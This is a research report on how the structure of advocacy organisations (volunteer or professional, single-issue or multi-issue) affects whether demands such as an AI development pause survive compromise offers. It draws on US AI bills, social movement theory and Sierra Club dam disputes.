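# How the Structure of Advocacy Organisations Affects Whether AI Safety Demands Survive Compromise

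## What does it mean for an advocacy group to hold or abandon a position?

An advocacy group is an organisation that tries to change law or policy without running for office. Such groups rarely get everything they ask for, and much of their work is deciding how to respond when they are offered less. For example, a group might campaign for a pause on frontier AI, meaning a halt to training the most capable AI systems until stated safety conditions are met. If a legislator asks it to endorse a bill that would make AI companies publish their safety plans and report accidents, the group has to decide whether to do so even though the bill would not stop any training runs.

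The group is hypothetical, but bills of both kinds exist. California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and the governor then signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had noted that the governor's signature would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. The law asks companies for safety protocols and transparency reports but sets no standard for how good the protocols must be. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

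The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the other end. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill includes a pause as well as a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above a threshold of computing power until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. In November 2026, both versions of the bill were still in committee.

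A group's full demand is the policy it publicly says is needed, which in the example is a pause. A compromise offer, such as the transparency bill, is a measure that grants part of that demand, often in exchange for the group's support or a concession from it.

### Four responses to an offer

A group that demands a pause and is offered a transparency law can refuse the offer. It can support the law as a first step and keep asking for the pause. It can support the law only if the bill meets its red lines, which are conditions it has stated in advance and requires of any deal. Or it can adopt the transparency law as its goal in place of the pause.

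A 2026 dispute in Congress produced clear cases of refusal and of conditional support, though the groups involved were concerned with state AI law rather than a pause. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It combined new federal safety duties with pre-emption, a rule in a higher government's law that stops lower governments from passing their own, often stricter, laws. For three years, with possible renewal, the draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. Issue One rejected the bill outright in *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy*, saying it gave AI companies "a free pass". In a letter convened by Demand Progress, more than 130 groups then asked congressional leaders to reject the draft (Orlando Advocate, *130+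 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*).

The policy institute LawAI also said that Congress should not pass the bill as it stood, but added that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". When the two representatives introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was similarly conditional. It objected to the pre-emption language and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Strictly, a list of changes that a group draws up after reading a bill is a bargaining position, and it becomes a red line only if the group has committed beforehand to walking away.

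First-step support is recognisable by its wording. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, says on its *bill endorsements* page that Congress has "a long way to go" before its policies fully protect Americans, and that "every step forward is valuable". In a press release from Encode, a youth-founded group that backed SB 53, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called greater transparency "an important step".

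Replacement is much harder to notice as it happens, because a group has little reason to announce it. The group moves its demand for a pause lower on its website, writes its next fundraising letter about enforcing the transparency law, and after a couple of years has nobody on staff working on a pause.

### Why first-step support is disputed

Some activists see endorsing the transparency bill as ordinary politics. They reason that legislatures often pass reforms in stages, that the group has not withdrawn any of its demand, and that it can return the following year to seek the rest. Others think the endorsement already abandons the position. The dispute persists partly because the two sides treat several separate disagreements as one.

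Whether a group that accepts a compromise has held its position depends partly on whether the offer is a portion of what it demanded. A union that asks for a 10% raise and gets 5% has half of what it wanted, but a transparency law is not half a pause, because training continues at full speed under it. Sanders made this point about slowing AI down when he said, in remarks that appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that a driver racing towards a cliff hits the brakes and does not merely ease off the pedal. The reply is that a pause with conditions needs somebody who can tell whether companies have met them, and reporting duties supply some of that information. That seems right, but the argument is stronger for a law that lets officials verify what companies report than for one that only makes companies publish something.

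An endorsement can also affect what everyone else believes. Common Dreams also covers an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about legislation that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined on November 30, 2026. Amodei proposed independent testing, power for the government to block unsafe models and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to build their successors, but he rejected a pause. Westover and Sheffield warned of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. They were criticising a company's proposal, but the same worry applies to an advocacy group's endorsement, if anything more strongly, because approval from a group known for wanting a pause is more valuable than a company's approval of itself.

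It also matters what a group must give up to get a bill passed. SB 53, as a state law, left other states free to go further. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would override existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A group could therefore endorse SB 53 as a first step and refuse the federal bill without contradicting itself. This holds even though both are mainly about disclosure and the federal bill, with its outside reviewers, is stronger in some respects.

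Finally, the two sides make different predictions. Those who speak of abandonment often expect lock-in, where a weak law makes a stronger one less likely later, while those who speak of ordinary politics expect the weak law to make the next one easier. A definition of abandonment can't settle which prediction is right, but it can avoid depending on either. A group that endorses the transparency bill and keeps pressing for a pause has kept its demand, even if the endorsement later proves to be a mistake.

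### What "structure" covers

People often attribute differences in how much groups concede to differences in their structure. "Structure" here covers at least six properties: whether the people doing the work are paid, where the money comes from, who decides on positions, how many issues the group takes up, what legal form it has, and how close it is to officials. These properties tend to occur together, so it is easy to treat them as one.

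Members can help fund an advocacy group without having much say in its positions, as *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (McCarthy and Zald, 1973) shows in its description of the citizens' lobby Common Cause. The group had about 30 professional staff, $250,000 in initial funding from wealthy backers, and a claimed 108,000 members who each paid $15 in dues. A large share of its money therefore came from members, but they had no serious role in making policy, short of withholding their dues, and the staff largely determined the group's positions. Pay is also a matter of degree. In the network of organisations around the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, McCarthy and Zald found full-time lawyers on $4,500 a year working with student volunteers who came for the summer.

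A group's legal form limits what it may do with its money. PauseAI US, which demands a pause on frontier AI development, is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the group may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. A group's closeness to officials can affect how early it learns of changes to a bill. In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and working for its passage. The California Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A sponsor is likely to hear about an amendment while it is still being negotiated, while a group without that access may learn of it afterwards.

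Two of the six properties matter most when comparing single-issue volunteer groups with professionalised organisations. In a volunteer group, unpaid members do most of the work and make most of the decisions. A single-issue group campaigns on one demand or one narrow problem. Some groups are both, some are only one of the two, and some are neither.

| | Single-issue | Multi-issue |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s | A local chapter of the League of Women Voters, which takes positions on many public questions |
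| Professional | National Council of Senior Citizens for Health Care through Social Security, early 1960s | Common Cause, early 1970s |

The National Council of Senior Citizens looked like a mass movement, but its main funder was the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. It campaigned only for public health insurance for the elderly, and by the end of 1961 it claimed 400,000 elderly members. McCarthy and Zald note that the organisation existed before it had this membership. Professional staff ran the rallies and wrote the press releases that local groups sent out under their own names.

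If the Clamshell Alliance proved more stubborn than Common Cause, we could not tell whether the reason was its reliance on volunteers or its single issue, because the two groups differ in both respects. Separating these explanations also requires groups from the table's other two cells, a professional group with one issue and a volunteer group with several. Many real groups are hard to place in the table. PauseAI US, for example, has a single demand, a small team and a growing network of volunteers, so its row depends on whether the team or the volunteers make its decisions.

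### Two definitions of professionalisation

Researchers disagree about what makes a group professional. McCarthy and Zald, who introduced the idea of the professional social movement organisation, said its leaders work on the cause full time and a large proportion of its resources comes from outside the aggrieved group it claims to represent. It has few or no members, or members who do little more than lend their names. It tries to influence policy towards a potential constituency and to give the impression of speaking for that constituency. They contrasted this with a "classical" model, in which the aggrieved people themselves supply the money, the labour and usually the leaders.

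The sociologist Robert Kleidman, who studied three American peace campaigns, defines professionalism more broadly in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, as the use of paid staff, whether funded by outside money, internal money or both. He means staff who lead and make decisions, not clerical workers, and he does not assume that they have particular credentials. He observes that paid staff and outside money tend to go together but are separable, and that reliance on each can range from none to total.

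A patients' association whose members fund a full-time director through their dues and vote on its platform every year is professional by Kleidman's definition but not by McCarthy and Zald's. If it then gives way on its platform, this counts as a professional group conceding only under Kleidman's broader definition. This report uses a definition between the two: a professionalised organisation is one run by paid staff, who usually raise money from people who do not take part in its decisions.

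### Measuring durability

Durability is the degree to which a group keeps its full demand, in public and in bargaining, after a compromise offer. It describes only the group's conduct. A group can hold to its demand for thirty years and get nothing, while one that gives up its demand within a month can still get a good law. Durability does harm if the demand was mistaken from the start.

To measure whether a group has held or abandoned a position, a researcher needs to know the group's demand before it was offered a compromise, the terms and date of the offer, how the group responded, and what happened to the demand afterwards. The response and the later demand must be recorded separately because they can vary independently. A group may refuse a transparency bill but, a year later, have reduced its own demand to a licensing scheme.

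Legislative records are good for the first observation. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 names supporters and opponents, and it lists the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade organisations as "opposed unless amended", the counterpart of conditional support. Such records are nearly useless for the second observation, because they list a group as a supporter whether it backs a bill as a first step or has given up all its other demands. Endorsement lists and joint letters have the same defect, and joint letters also hide differences between signatories. Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU both signed the Demand Progress letter, but the shared text doesn't show which signatories would have accepted a bill with narrower pre-emption.

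Testimony is more informative, since a legislator can ask a witness directly whether the bill is enough. Scorecards, the ratings that many American groups give legislators for their votes, are also more informative. A pause group that gives a legislator full marks for a transparency vote has told its supporters that it now counts such a vote as success. Leaving a coalition is even stronger evidence because the group loses allies, but groups also leave over money and personalities, so a researcher would have to find out why the group left.

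Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the least reliable when used alone. A group can easily keep the word "pause" on its website while its lobbyist works for something else. The best-documented recent case of such a gap concerns a company, Anthropic. In October 2026 a draft federal AI bill that it had shared with congressional offices reached the press. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that since 2024 the company had said Congress should override state AI safety law only in return for "a very strong federal standard". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that the draft contained no such standard. Cimino's defence was that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that its pre-emption language would change. Whoever is right, the dispute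 could not have been had without the text of the draft. The episode also shows that a red line constrains people very little when its key term is as vague as "very strong".

A group's public statements can also understate its demands. The Center for AI Policy offered to comment on draft bills in private, and a group that does this may press for far more in private than in public. Interviews and leaked or archived drafts help reveal these private demands, but usually only years later.

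Two further problems would remain even with perfect records. Some groups lower their demand before anyone makes an offer because they expect to have to, and a study that tracks changes only after the offer would count them as having held their position fully. Other groups close before they can be assessed. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, wrote in an appeal for donations that the group had failed to get money from its traditional donors and would have to shut down unless it found more within 30 days. A study that looked only at groups still working several years after an offer would miss any that closed in the meantime. If funders had left some of those groups for being too stubborn, the study would overstate how willing advocacy groups in general were to compromise.

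## Why would a group's structure affect what it concedes?

A group's structure probably affects how it answers a compromise offer because it influences whose support the group needs to keep. An organisation that will run out of money in 30 days has to consider how its donors would react if it refused. A group of unpaid members who meet in a library has less reason to worry about donors, but it may worry that members will stop coming to meetings. Theorists who explain why organisations give way have mostly looked at leaders, funders and officials, while those who explain why organisations hold firm have looked at what members can do when they are unhappy. One organisation can face all of these pressures at once.

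### Leaders who protect the organisation

The sociologist Robert Michels joined the German Social Democratic Party as a student, held posts in it for several years and grew disillusioned with its leaders. In *Political Parties* (1911) he asked why a handful of officials ran a party committed to equality. His answer, the "iron law of oligarchy", was that a few people end up controlling every large organisation.

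The argument is that a mass party has to delegate because it cannot call all its members together for every decision. The delegates learn parliamentary procedure, edit the party newspaper and control the funds, and after some years ordinary members would struggle to replace them. Most members don't try, since few attend meetings. A former factory worker who has become a salaried official would lose income and standing if he lost his post. He and his colleagues come to value the organisation for its own sake, and they avoid anything that might lead the state to suppress it.

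The best-known critique of this view is Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash's article *Social Movement Organizations* (1966). They call the view the Weber-Michels model because it also draws on Max Weber's work on bureaucracy. The model implies that a movement organisation will become more conservative over time and will replace its original aim with another, often its own survival. This replacement is called goal displacement.

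Michels's reasoning suggests that the director of the pause group in the earlier example will decide whether to accept the transparency bill by asking how refusing would affect the organisation. If refusing would endanger the group, the director will accept, probably without consulting the members, and call the result a success. The theory gives no particular reason to expect a concession if refusing wouldn't harm the group.

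The Townsend movement is a standard example of goal displacement. In the 1930s Francis Townsend, a California doctor, demanded a federal pension of $200 a month for nearly everyone over 60. Congress instead passed the much less generous Social Security Act of 1935. Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study describes how, as supporters drifted away, the leaders kept local clubs going with social events and sales of products such as vitamins, while the pension plan remained an official goal. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, group this study with several others that followed a single organisation over time and typically found that its structure and goals shifted in response to outside pressure. But one of those studies, by Joseph Gusfield, fits poorly with Michels's argument, because the Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept demanding total abstinence after Prohibition ended, even though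 it lost standing with the middle class as a result.

Michels joins two claims that need not go together, one about who controls an organisation and one about what they do with that control. Leaders who want to protect their posts will compromise if the organisation's survival depends on people who favour compromise, but will refuse if it depends on donors who gave money for a pause. The German party officials Michels described feared the state, which had banned their party's organisations from 1878 to 1890. An advocacy group in a country that protects free association has less to fear from the state, and its leaders may worry more about their own supporters.

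### Organisation as a substitute for disruption

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made a different argument in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), based on four American movements: the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They reasoned that poor people have little money or influence to trade, so their power comes from disruption. When poor people strike, resist evictions or riot, officials make concessions to restore order.

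Organisers then try to make this power permanent by enrolling members, electing officers and holding conventions. This takes up time that people could have spent on protest. Officials often welcome the new organisation because they can consult it and fund it, and its leaders begin to spend their days maintaining those relationships. When the unrest dies down, officials lose interest, and the organisation has less influence than the unruly crowd it replaced. Kleidman, summarising the argument, notes that paid staff are especially exposed to co-optation, in which elites neutralise critics by drawing them in.

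On this account, a group may concede its tactics first. The pause group could keep its full demand on its website but call off its sit-ins in return for a seat on an advisory panel. A researcher who recorded only the demand would conclude that the group had conceded nothing, although Piven and Cloward would say it had given up what made officials listen to it.

The civil rights movement, one of Piven and Cloward's own cases, also provides the main evidence against their argument. Kleidman, drawing on work by Aldon Morris, describes how two organisations with paid staff, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation and the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, trained civil rights leaders in nonviolent mass protest. Formal organisations can therefore prepare people for disruption as well as divert them from it. It is also easy to blame organisations for a decline that was coming anyway, because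 waves of protest tend to subside whatever anyone does, and organisations built during a wave are still there when it ends. Piven and Cloward's argument seems strongest for groups with a real capacity to disrupt, and forty volunteers who want a pause on AI training have little of that capacity to lose.

### Funders and access to officials

A funder can influence a group's position without giving instructions. A group that uses a grant to hire staff and rent an office can keep paying for them only if the funder renews, so the director considers how the funder will react before answering a compromise offer. After a few rounds, staff may stop proposing positions they expect the funder to dislike.

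*Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* (Freeman, 1979) gives an example of a group losing a patron's support over a position it took. The National Organization for Women (NOW), founded in 1966, worked from an office that a union provided. It lost the office in 1967 after it endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the US Constitution. Many unions opposed the amendment at the time because they thought it would undo labour laws that protected women. The episode shows that patrons can punish positions they dislike, but also that a group can decide to accept the punishment, as NOW did even though it was young and needed an office.

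Funding can also make a movement more moderate without changing any group's position. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert argued in 1986 that wealthy donors responded to the civil rights movement by funding moderate, fairly professional organisations. *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for a University of Wisconsin–Madison course on social movements, summarises their finding as that elite money went mostly to moderates. If moderate groups receive more money, they will hire more people and appear in more hearings, while radical groups shrink. The movement would then look more moderate at the end of the decade than at the start, even if every group still held its original position. This is a serious objection to treating the moderation of well-funded groups as proof that funding moderated them, and only evidence that follows the same groups over time can answer it.

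Dependence on officials works in a similar way. A legislator's aide takes a lobbyist's calls because the lobbyist is useful, but can stop at any time. Her value to her employer depends partly on those calls, so the lobbyist has a reason to advise against publicly refusing an offer if that would embarrass the legislator. She also regularly hears the aide's view of what is politically possible, and may come to share it. If the theory is right, groups with good access will accept offers earlier and criticise them less.

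But access also gives a group information about the other side. A lobbyist who knows that a legislator is two votes short and needs the group's endorsement to win them is in a better position to refuse than an outsider who has to guess. An outside group may accept a poor offer because it doesn't know that a better one is available. Access probably makes a group's decisions better informed, which would sometimes lead it to concede and sometimes to hold out.

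### Members who work for the cause

The argument for expecting volunteers to concede less begins with Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson's *Incentive Systems* (1961), which classifies organisations by what people get in return for taking part. Material incentives are money and things with a money value. Solidary incentives are the pleasures of belonging, such as friendship and status. Purposive incentives are the sense of doing something worthwhile by helping to achieve the organisation's stated aims.

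Most employees would stay in their jobs if their employer changed its product, because they would still be paid. A volunteer whose only reward is serving the group's purpose loses that reward if the purpose changes. If she joined to stop large training runs and the group replaces that demand with a transparency law, she may do less or leave. Leaders who rely on her work will anticipate this, so Clark and Wilson's theory implies that they will refuse an offer that requires them to drop the full demand. Endorsing the law as a first step is less risky for them, provided members believe the campaign for a pause will continue.

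In practice, few volunteers work for the purpose alone. People make friends in a campaign and may stay for them after the aim has changed, as the later history of the Townsend clubs suggests. Purposive members also want to feel that they are making progress. After five years of refusals and no law, some may leave for the same reason that others would have left after a compromise. The theory also does not distinguish volunteer groups from professionalised organisations. A person who posts a $50 cheque to a staff-run group gets nothing in return except the advancement of its purpose, and she can stop giving. But she usually lacks an active member's detailed knowledge of the negotiations.

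Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) shows why it matters whether dissatisfied members leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try to change the organisation instead. Hirschman noted that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may move their children to private schools.

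The same process can turn a small concession into a large one. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members insist on a pause and 40 would be content with a transparency law. The threat of resignations has restrained the leaders so far, but they then adopt the transparency law as the group's goal, and 30 of the 60 resign in protest. The remaining members favour the weaker aim by 40 to 30, so a vote to restore the old demand would now fail.

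Hirschman also thought that members with nowhere else to go would use voice most energetically. His example was the Republican Party's nomination of Barry Goldwater in 1964. Committed conservatives could not plausibly join the Democrats, so they worked to move their own party. This implies that a volunteer group will be firmest when its members have votes and no rival group makes the same demand. If a stricter pause group exists, the hardliners can join it, and the group they leave will become more moderate even though the demand survives elsewhere.

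Both exit and voice depend on members noticing what has happened. They will notice an endorsement at a press conference but may miss a gradual replacement of the demand, so a membership that would have rejected an open concession can lose its position without ever voting on it. Voice also needs a channel, and Common Cause's dues-payers could leave but had hardly any voice.

### Negotiators whose members can say no

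The theories so far treat members who hold firm as a constraint on leaders. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why a negotiator might want such a constraint. Schelling observed that union leaders sometimes raise their members' expectations before wage talks. If they want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60, they persuade the members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would bring back much less. Management then has to believe that the leaders could not get their members to accept $1.60 even if they wanted to, so it has no reason to offer it.

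Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level negotiators bargain with each other, and at the second each has to get the agreement ratified at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win ratification the "win-set". A negotiator with a small win-set can demand more, but a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

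Suppose every possible law falls on a scale from 0 (no law) to 100 (the full demand), and a legislator would go as high as 60 to win a group's support. If the group's members would ratify anything from 30 upwards, a legislator who knows this can offer 30. If they would reject anything below 55, the legislator has to offer at least 55. If they would reject anything below 65, there will be no deal.

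The group usually doesn't know how far the legislator will go. Suppose the legislator's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The group states a minimum of *m*, and the legislator grants exactly *m* if the limit allows it and nothing otherwise. The group's expected result is then *m* × (1 − *m*/100). A minimum of 30 gives an expected result of 21, a minimum of 50 gives 25, a minimum of 80 gives 16, and a minimum of 100 gives 0. The numbers are invented and real bargaining goes on for more than one round, but the example illustrates how firmness can improve the result up to a point and then make it worse.

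Schelling and Putnam therefore predict that a group whose members must approve a deal will hold out for better terms, but will more often end up with no deal. Its red lines will also be more credible than those of a staff-run group, because its negotiator cannot drop them without the members' approval. This works only if the members' power is real and the other side knows about it. A legislator who believes that the leaders can persuade their members to accept a deal will ignore the threat of rejection.

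A bigger problem for most advocacy groups is that they lack the veto Putnam's ratifiers have. A treaty does not bind a country that has not ratified it, but a legislature can pass a transparency law whatever the pause group's members decide. The members control only their group's endorsement, and if they demand too much for it, the bill's author can seek another group's. Putnam also discussed "involuntary defection", in which a negotiator agrees to a deal in good faith and then fails to get it ratified. A legislator who fears this may prefer to deal with a professionalised organisation whose director can commit it on the spot. A volunteer group's bargaining advantage therefore depends on whether it can block the bill, or at least withhold support that no other group can supply.

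### When organisations radicalise, merge or split

Zald and Ash did not deny that organisations sometimes follow the path Michels described. Their objection was to the idea that they had to. The article grew out of a seminar on social movements in 1963, where, as Garner and Zald (2012), in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, recall, the class discussed how an organisation might vanish, grow, split, merge with others, become more radical or develop internal democracy. (Garner is Ash's later name. She chose the final exam over a term paper because she considered herself lazy, and Zald thought her answer could become an article.)

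They expected Michels's pattern mainly in what they called becalmed movements, which have a secure niche and some steady resources but are neither winning nor losing. In these movements, leaders control jobs and money while the members' enthusiasm has faded. But if the leaders are more committed to radical goals than the members are, they predicted that members' apathy would make the organisation more radical, because nobody would restrain the leaders. They expected organisations that compete for supporters to follow shifts in those supporters' opinions, in either direction. They thought splits were more likely in groups that demand a great deal from their members and in those whose beliefs encourage people to question authority. They expected coalitions and mergers to be more likely when success seems close or when the groups are pursuing one indivisible goal.

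A compromise offer can change several of these conditions at once. It may convince a group that success is near, and so lead it to join a coalition with organisations that want less. It may also give members who already distrusted their leaders a specific reason to do so. Because the theory allows for so many outcomes, it is hard to refute, and it is useful only if a researcher measures the conditions before the offer arrives. Even so, the point about committed leaders seriously weakens the simple view that paid staff make an organisation moderate.

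*Radical Transformation of Organizational Goals* (Jenkins, 1977) describes the National Council of Churches, a federation of American denominations whose ministry to migrant farm workers moved from providing services to supporting the union that Cesar Chavez led. The paid staff were more radical than the churchgoers they served. They could do this because ordinary members had little control over them, the same condition that Michels blamed for conservatism. Kleidman cites the study as evidence that paid leaders can be more radical than volunteers.

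If the staff of a pause group care more about the pause than its members do, letting the members vote on an offer makes a concession more likely. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show the need to know what the people making the decision want and how they came to be there, as well as who they are. People who take a badly paid job at an advocacy group often do so because they believe in its cause more strongly than the average supporter.

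### What formal structure did in the pro-choice movement

Suzanne Staggenborg's *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988) compares 13 groups that campaigned for legal abortion. Some were national and others were based in Illinois and Chicago. They included the National Abortion Rights Action League (NARAL) and the Chicago Women's Liberation Union. Staggenborg reconstructed each group's history from its documents and from interviews with leaders and activists.

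Staggenborg distinguished professionalisation from formalisation. A group was professionalised if its leaders made a paid career of movement work, and formalised if it had written procedures, a fixed division of labour and rules for membership. She found that entrepreneurs, who were often unpaid, founded groups and invented tactics, while professional managers tended to formalise the groups they took over. Formalised groups lasted longer, especially when public interest was low, and their staff had time to sit on coalition committees. These groups also favoured institutional tactics such as lobbying over direct action.

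Two later works support parts of this account. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) reports that professionalisation has helped movements survive, with the abortion rights movement as the typical case, but has coincided with less tactical innovation. Staggenborg (1995), in *The Pro-Choice Movement*, credits the legalisation of abortion in 1973 to a small group of activists who built on the momentum of other 1960s movements.

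Her findings don't show that formal groups concede more, because she studied survival and tactics, and a group can lobby for decades without changing its demands. It is also unclear how much of the preference for lobbying came from formal structure. Before the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, the pro-choice movement lacked strong organisations but still used lobbying and litigation alongside demonstrations and abortion referral services, according to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. After 1973 its opponents turned to legislatures, which gave every pro-choice group a reason to lobby, whatever its structure.

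Groups that differ in structure may also differ in belief, which makes the effect of structure hard to isolate. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list's summary of his work, John McCarthy found that pro-life groups relied on volunteers and church support and had relatively little money, while pro-choice groups relied on donations from scattered supporters. He attributed the difference to social ties, since churches already brought pro-life supporters together and pro-choice supporters had no equivalent. If pro-life volunteers proved less willing to compromise than pro-choice staff, their religious convictions might explain it better than their lack of salaries.

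### Where volunteer groups should be weaker

Staggenborg's finding about survival bears on whether demands last, because a group can only hold to a demand while it exists. A legislature may take ten years to move from a transparency law to anything stronger, and somebody has to attend the hearings in each of those years. Volunteers have jobs and children, and they burn out. If members stop coming, there may be nobody left to press the group's demand when the next offer arrives, even if the group never formally abandoned it.

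Small volunteer groups can last a long time in a hostile climate. Verta Taylor used archives and interviews with 57 women to study American women's rights activism between 1945 and the 1960s, when the movement was supposedly dead. She found that it survived through organisations with strong commitment, an exclusive membership and centralised control. Volunteer groups that want to grow don't usually have these features, and a group that adopts them to protect its demand may have to give up on recruiting many people.

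An offer can also split a group into those who accept it and those who refuse it, and each side may claim to be the original group. The demand then survives in only one of them, with perhaps half the people behind it. If anyone can join and vote, newcomers can also change a group's position. The Chicago Women's Liberation Union dissolved in 1977 after years of conflict that included attempts by members of left-wing sects to take it over. Whether newcomers make a group more extreme or more moderate, the old members' commitment offers little protection once they are outvoted.

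Volunteers also largely choose their own work. Some members of a pause group will care about data centres and others about jobs or military AI, and it is difficult to tell unpaid members to stop pursuing those issues. A group can therefore lose its focus without receiving any offer. A strict single-issue rule helps, but members have to be willing to enforce it.

A group with no paid leaders can still have leaders. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay that circulated in the early 1970s, Jo Freeman argued that every group has them, and that informal leaders may be harder to hold to account because nobody has acknowledged their position. If one well-connected volunteer handles all the contact with a legislator's office, she may agree to a compromise before the other members know about the offer.

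The table shows what each account predicts when a group receives an offer well short of its full demand. The last column gives a result that would count against the account.

| Account | Professionalised organisation | Volunteer group | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michels: leaders protect the organisation | Accepts if a refusal would threaten its survival or its leaders' posts | Holds firm until it has entrenched leaders of its own | Leaders refuse offers at serious cost to the organisation |
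| Piven and Cloward: organisation replaces disruption | Gives up disruptive tactics in return for recognition, perhaps keeping its demand on paper | Keeps up disruption while unrest lasts | Disruption continues after the group gains staff and recognition |
| Dependence on funders and officials | Accepts offers that its patrons favour and refuses those they oppose | Is less affected, unless it needs a patron's money or premises | Groups regularly defy their main patrons |
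| Clark and Wilson: purpose as payment | Staff stay if the purpose changes, though donors may leave | Refuses to drop its demand, or loses members | Volunteers stay and work as hard after the group drops its demand |
| Hirschman: exit and voice | Dissatisfied donors leave, and the position drifts | Is firm if members have votes and no rival group to join; moderates if hardliners leave | Committed members leave and the group still returns to its old demand |
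| Schelling and Putnam: members can reject a deal | Settles more often, on lower terms | Gets better terms or no deal, if the legislator needs its support | Legislators offer no more to groups whose members must approve the deal |
| Zald and Ash, Jenkins: commitment of those in control | Is firmer than its supporters if its staff are more committed | Follows its members, who may be more moderate than paid staff | Staff control leads to moderation even where staff are the most committed |
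| Burnout | Keeps pressing its demand while the money lasts | Stops campaigning without giving up its demand | Volunteer groups stay as active as staffed ones for years after an offer |
| Splits | Loses individual employees, but usually stays in one piece | Divides into groups that accept and refuse | Volunteer groups divide no more often than staffed ones |
| Capture by new members | Changes position when its board or director changes | Changes position when enough newcomers vote | Positions stay the same despite a large turnover of voting members |
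| Loss of focus | Keeps to its work plan, or follows new grants | Drifts towards whatever interests its active members | Volunteer groups keep to one issue without rules that require it |

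## What did environmental groups do when offered a deal?

Environmental groups in the United States have often split over compromise offers, and the Sierra Club has left the fullest record of these splits. The club, founded in 1892, has paid staff, a board elected by its members, and ballots in which members can vote directly on its positions, so its records show separately what staff, directors and members wanted. In later disputes over forests, climate legislation and fracking, the disagreement was mostly between organisations.

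### Echo Park and Glen Canyon

In the early 1950s the federal government planned a series of dams called the Colorado River Storage Project. One of them, at Echo Park, would have flooded canyons in Dinosaur National Monument, part of the national park system. The Sierra Club and its allies demanded that Congress remove it from the plan, because they thought a dam in one protected area would encourage developers to ask for others.

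The Sierra Club was still small, counting 9,972 members in its review of 1955 (Sierra Club, 1956). Volunteers sat on the board, and David Brower, the executive director since 1952, travelled constantly to Washington. A separate organisation, Trustees for Conservation, did the lobbying because it was legally allowed to.

The first offer came in the summer of 1955. The Senate had passed the bill with the Echo Park dam in it, and the bill's managers in the House then deleted the dam. This nominally gave the conservationists what they wanted, but they suspected that the dam would be put back later. Brower and others called on their supporters to oppose the entire project until its planners had found substitutes for Echo Park. Congress received a great many letters, and on July 26 the House shelved the bill.

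The second offer was better, and the conservationists accepted it in a press release reprinted in *War for the Colorado River*. Congressmen from the region guaranteed that they would not put the Echo Park dam back in the bill, and the managers agreed to add two provisions. One required the government to protect Rainbow Bridge National Monument from the reservoir behind the project's Glen Canyon dam. The other stated that no dam or reservoir under the act should lie within any national park or monument. *Dollars into Dust*, a chapter of the same book, places the negotiations in January 1956 and notes that two senior members of the House committee had concluded months earlier that the bill could not pass with Echo Park in it.

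The conservationists were able to refuse a weak assurance and get a written rule because they could block the bill, as Schelling and Putnam's bargaining theories predict. Once they had the rule, the coalition withdrew its opposition. According to Intermountain Histories' *Echo Park Dam and the Early Environmental Movement*, Brower tried at the last moment to persuade the club to oppose the whole project, but failed.

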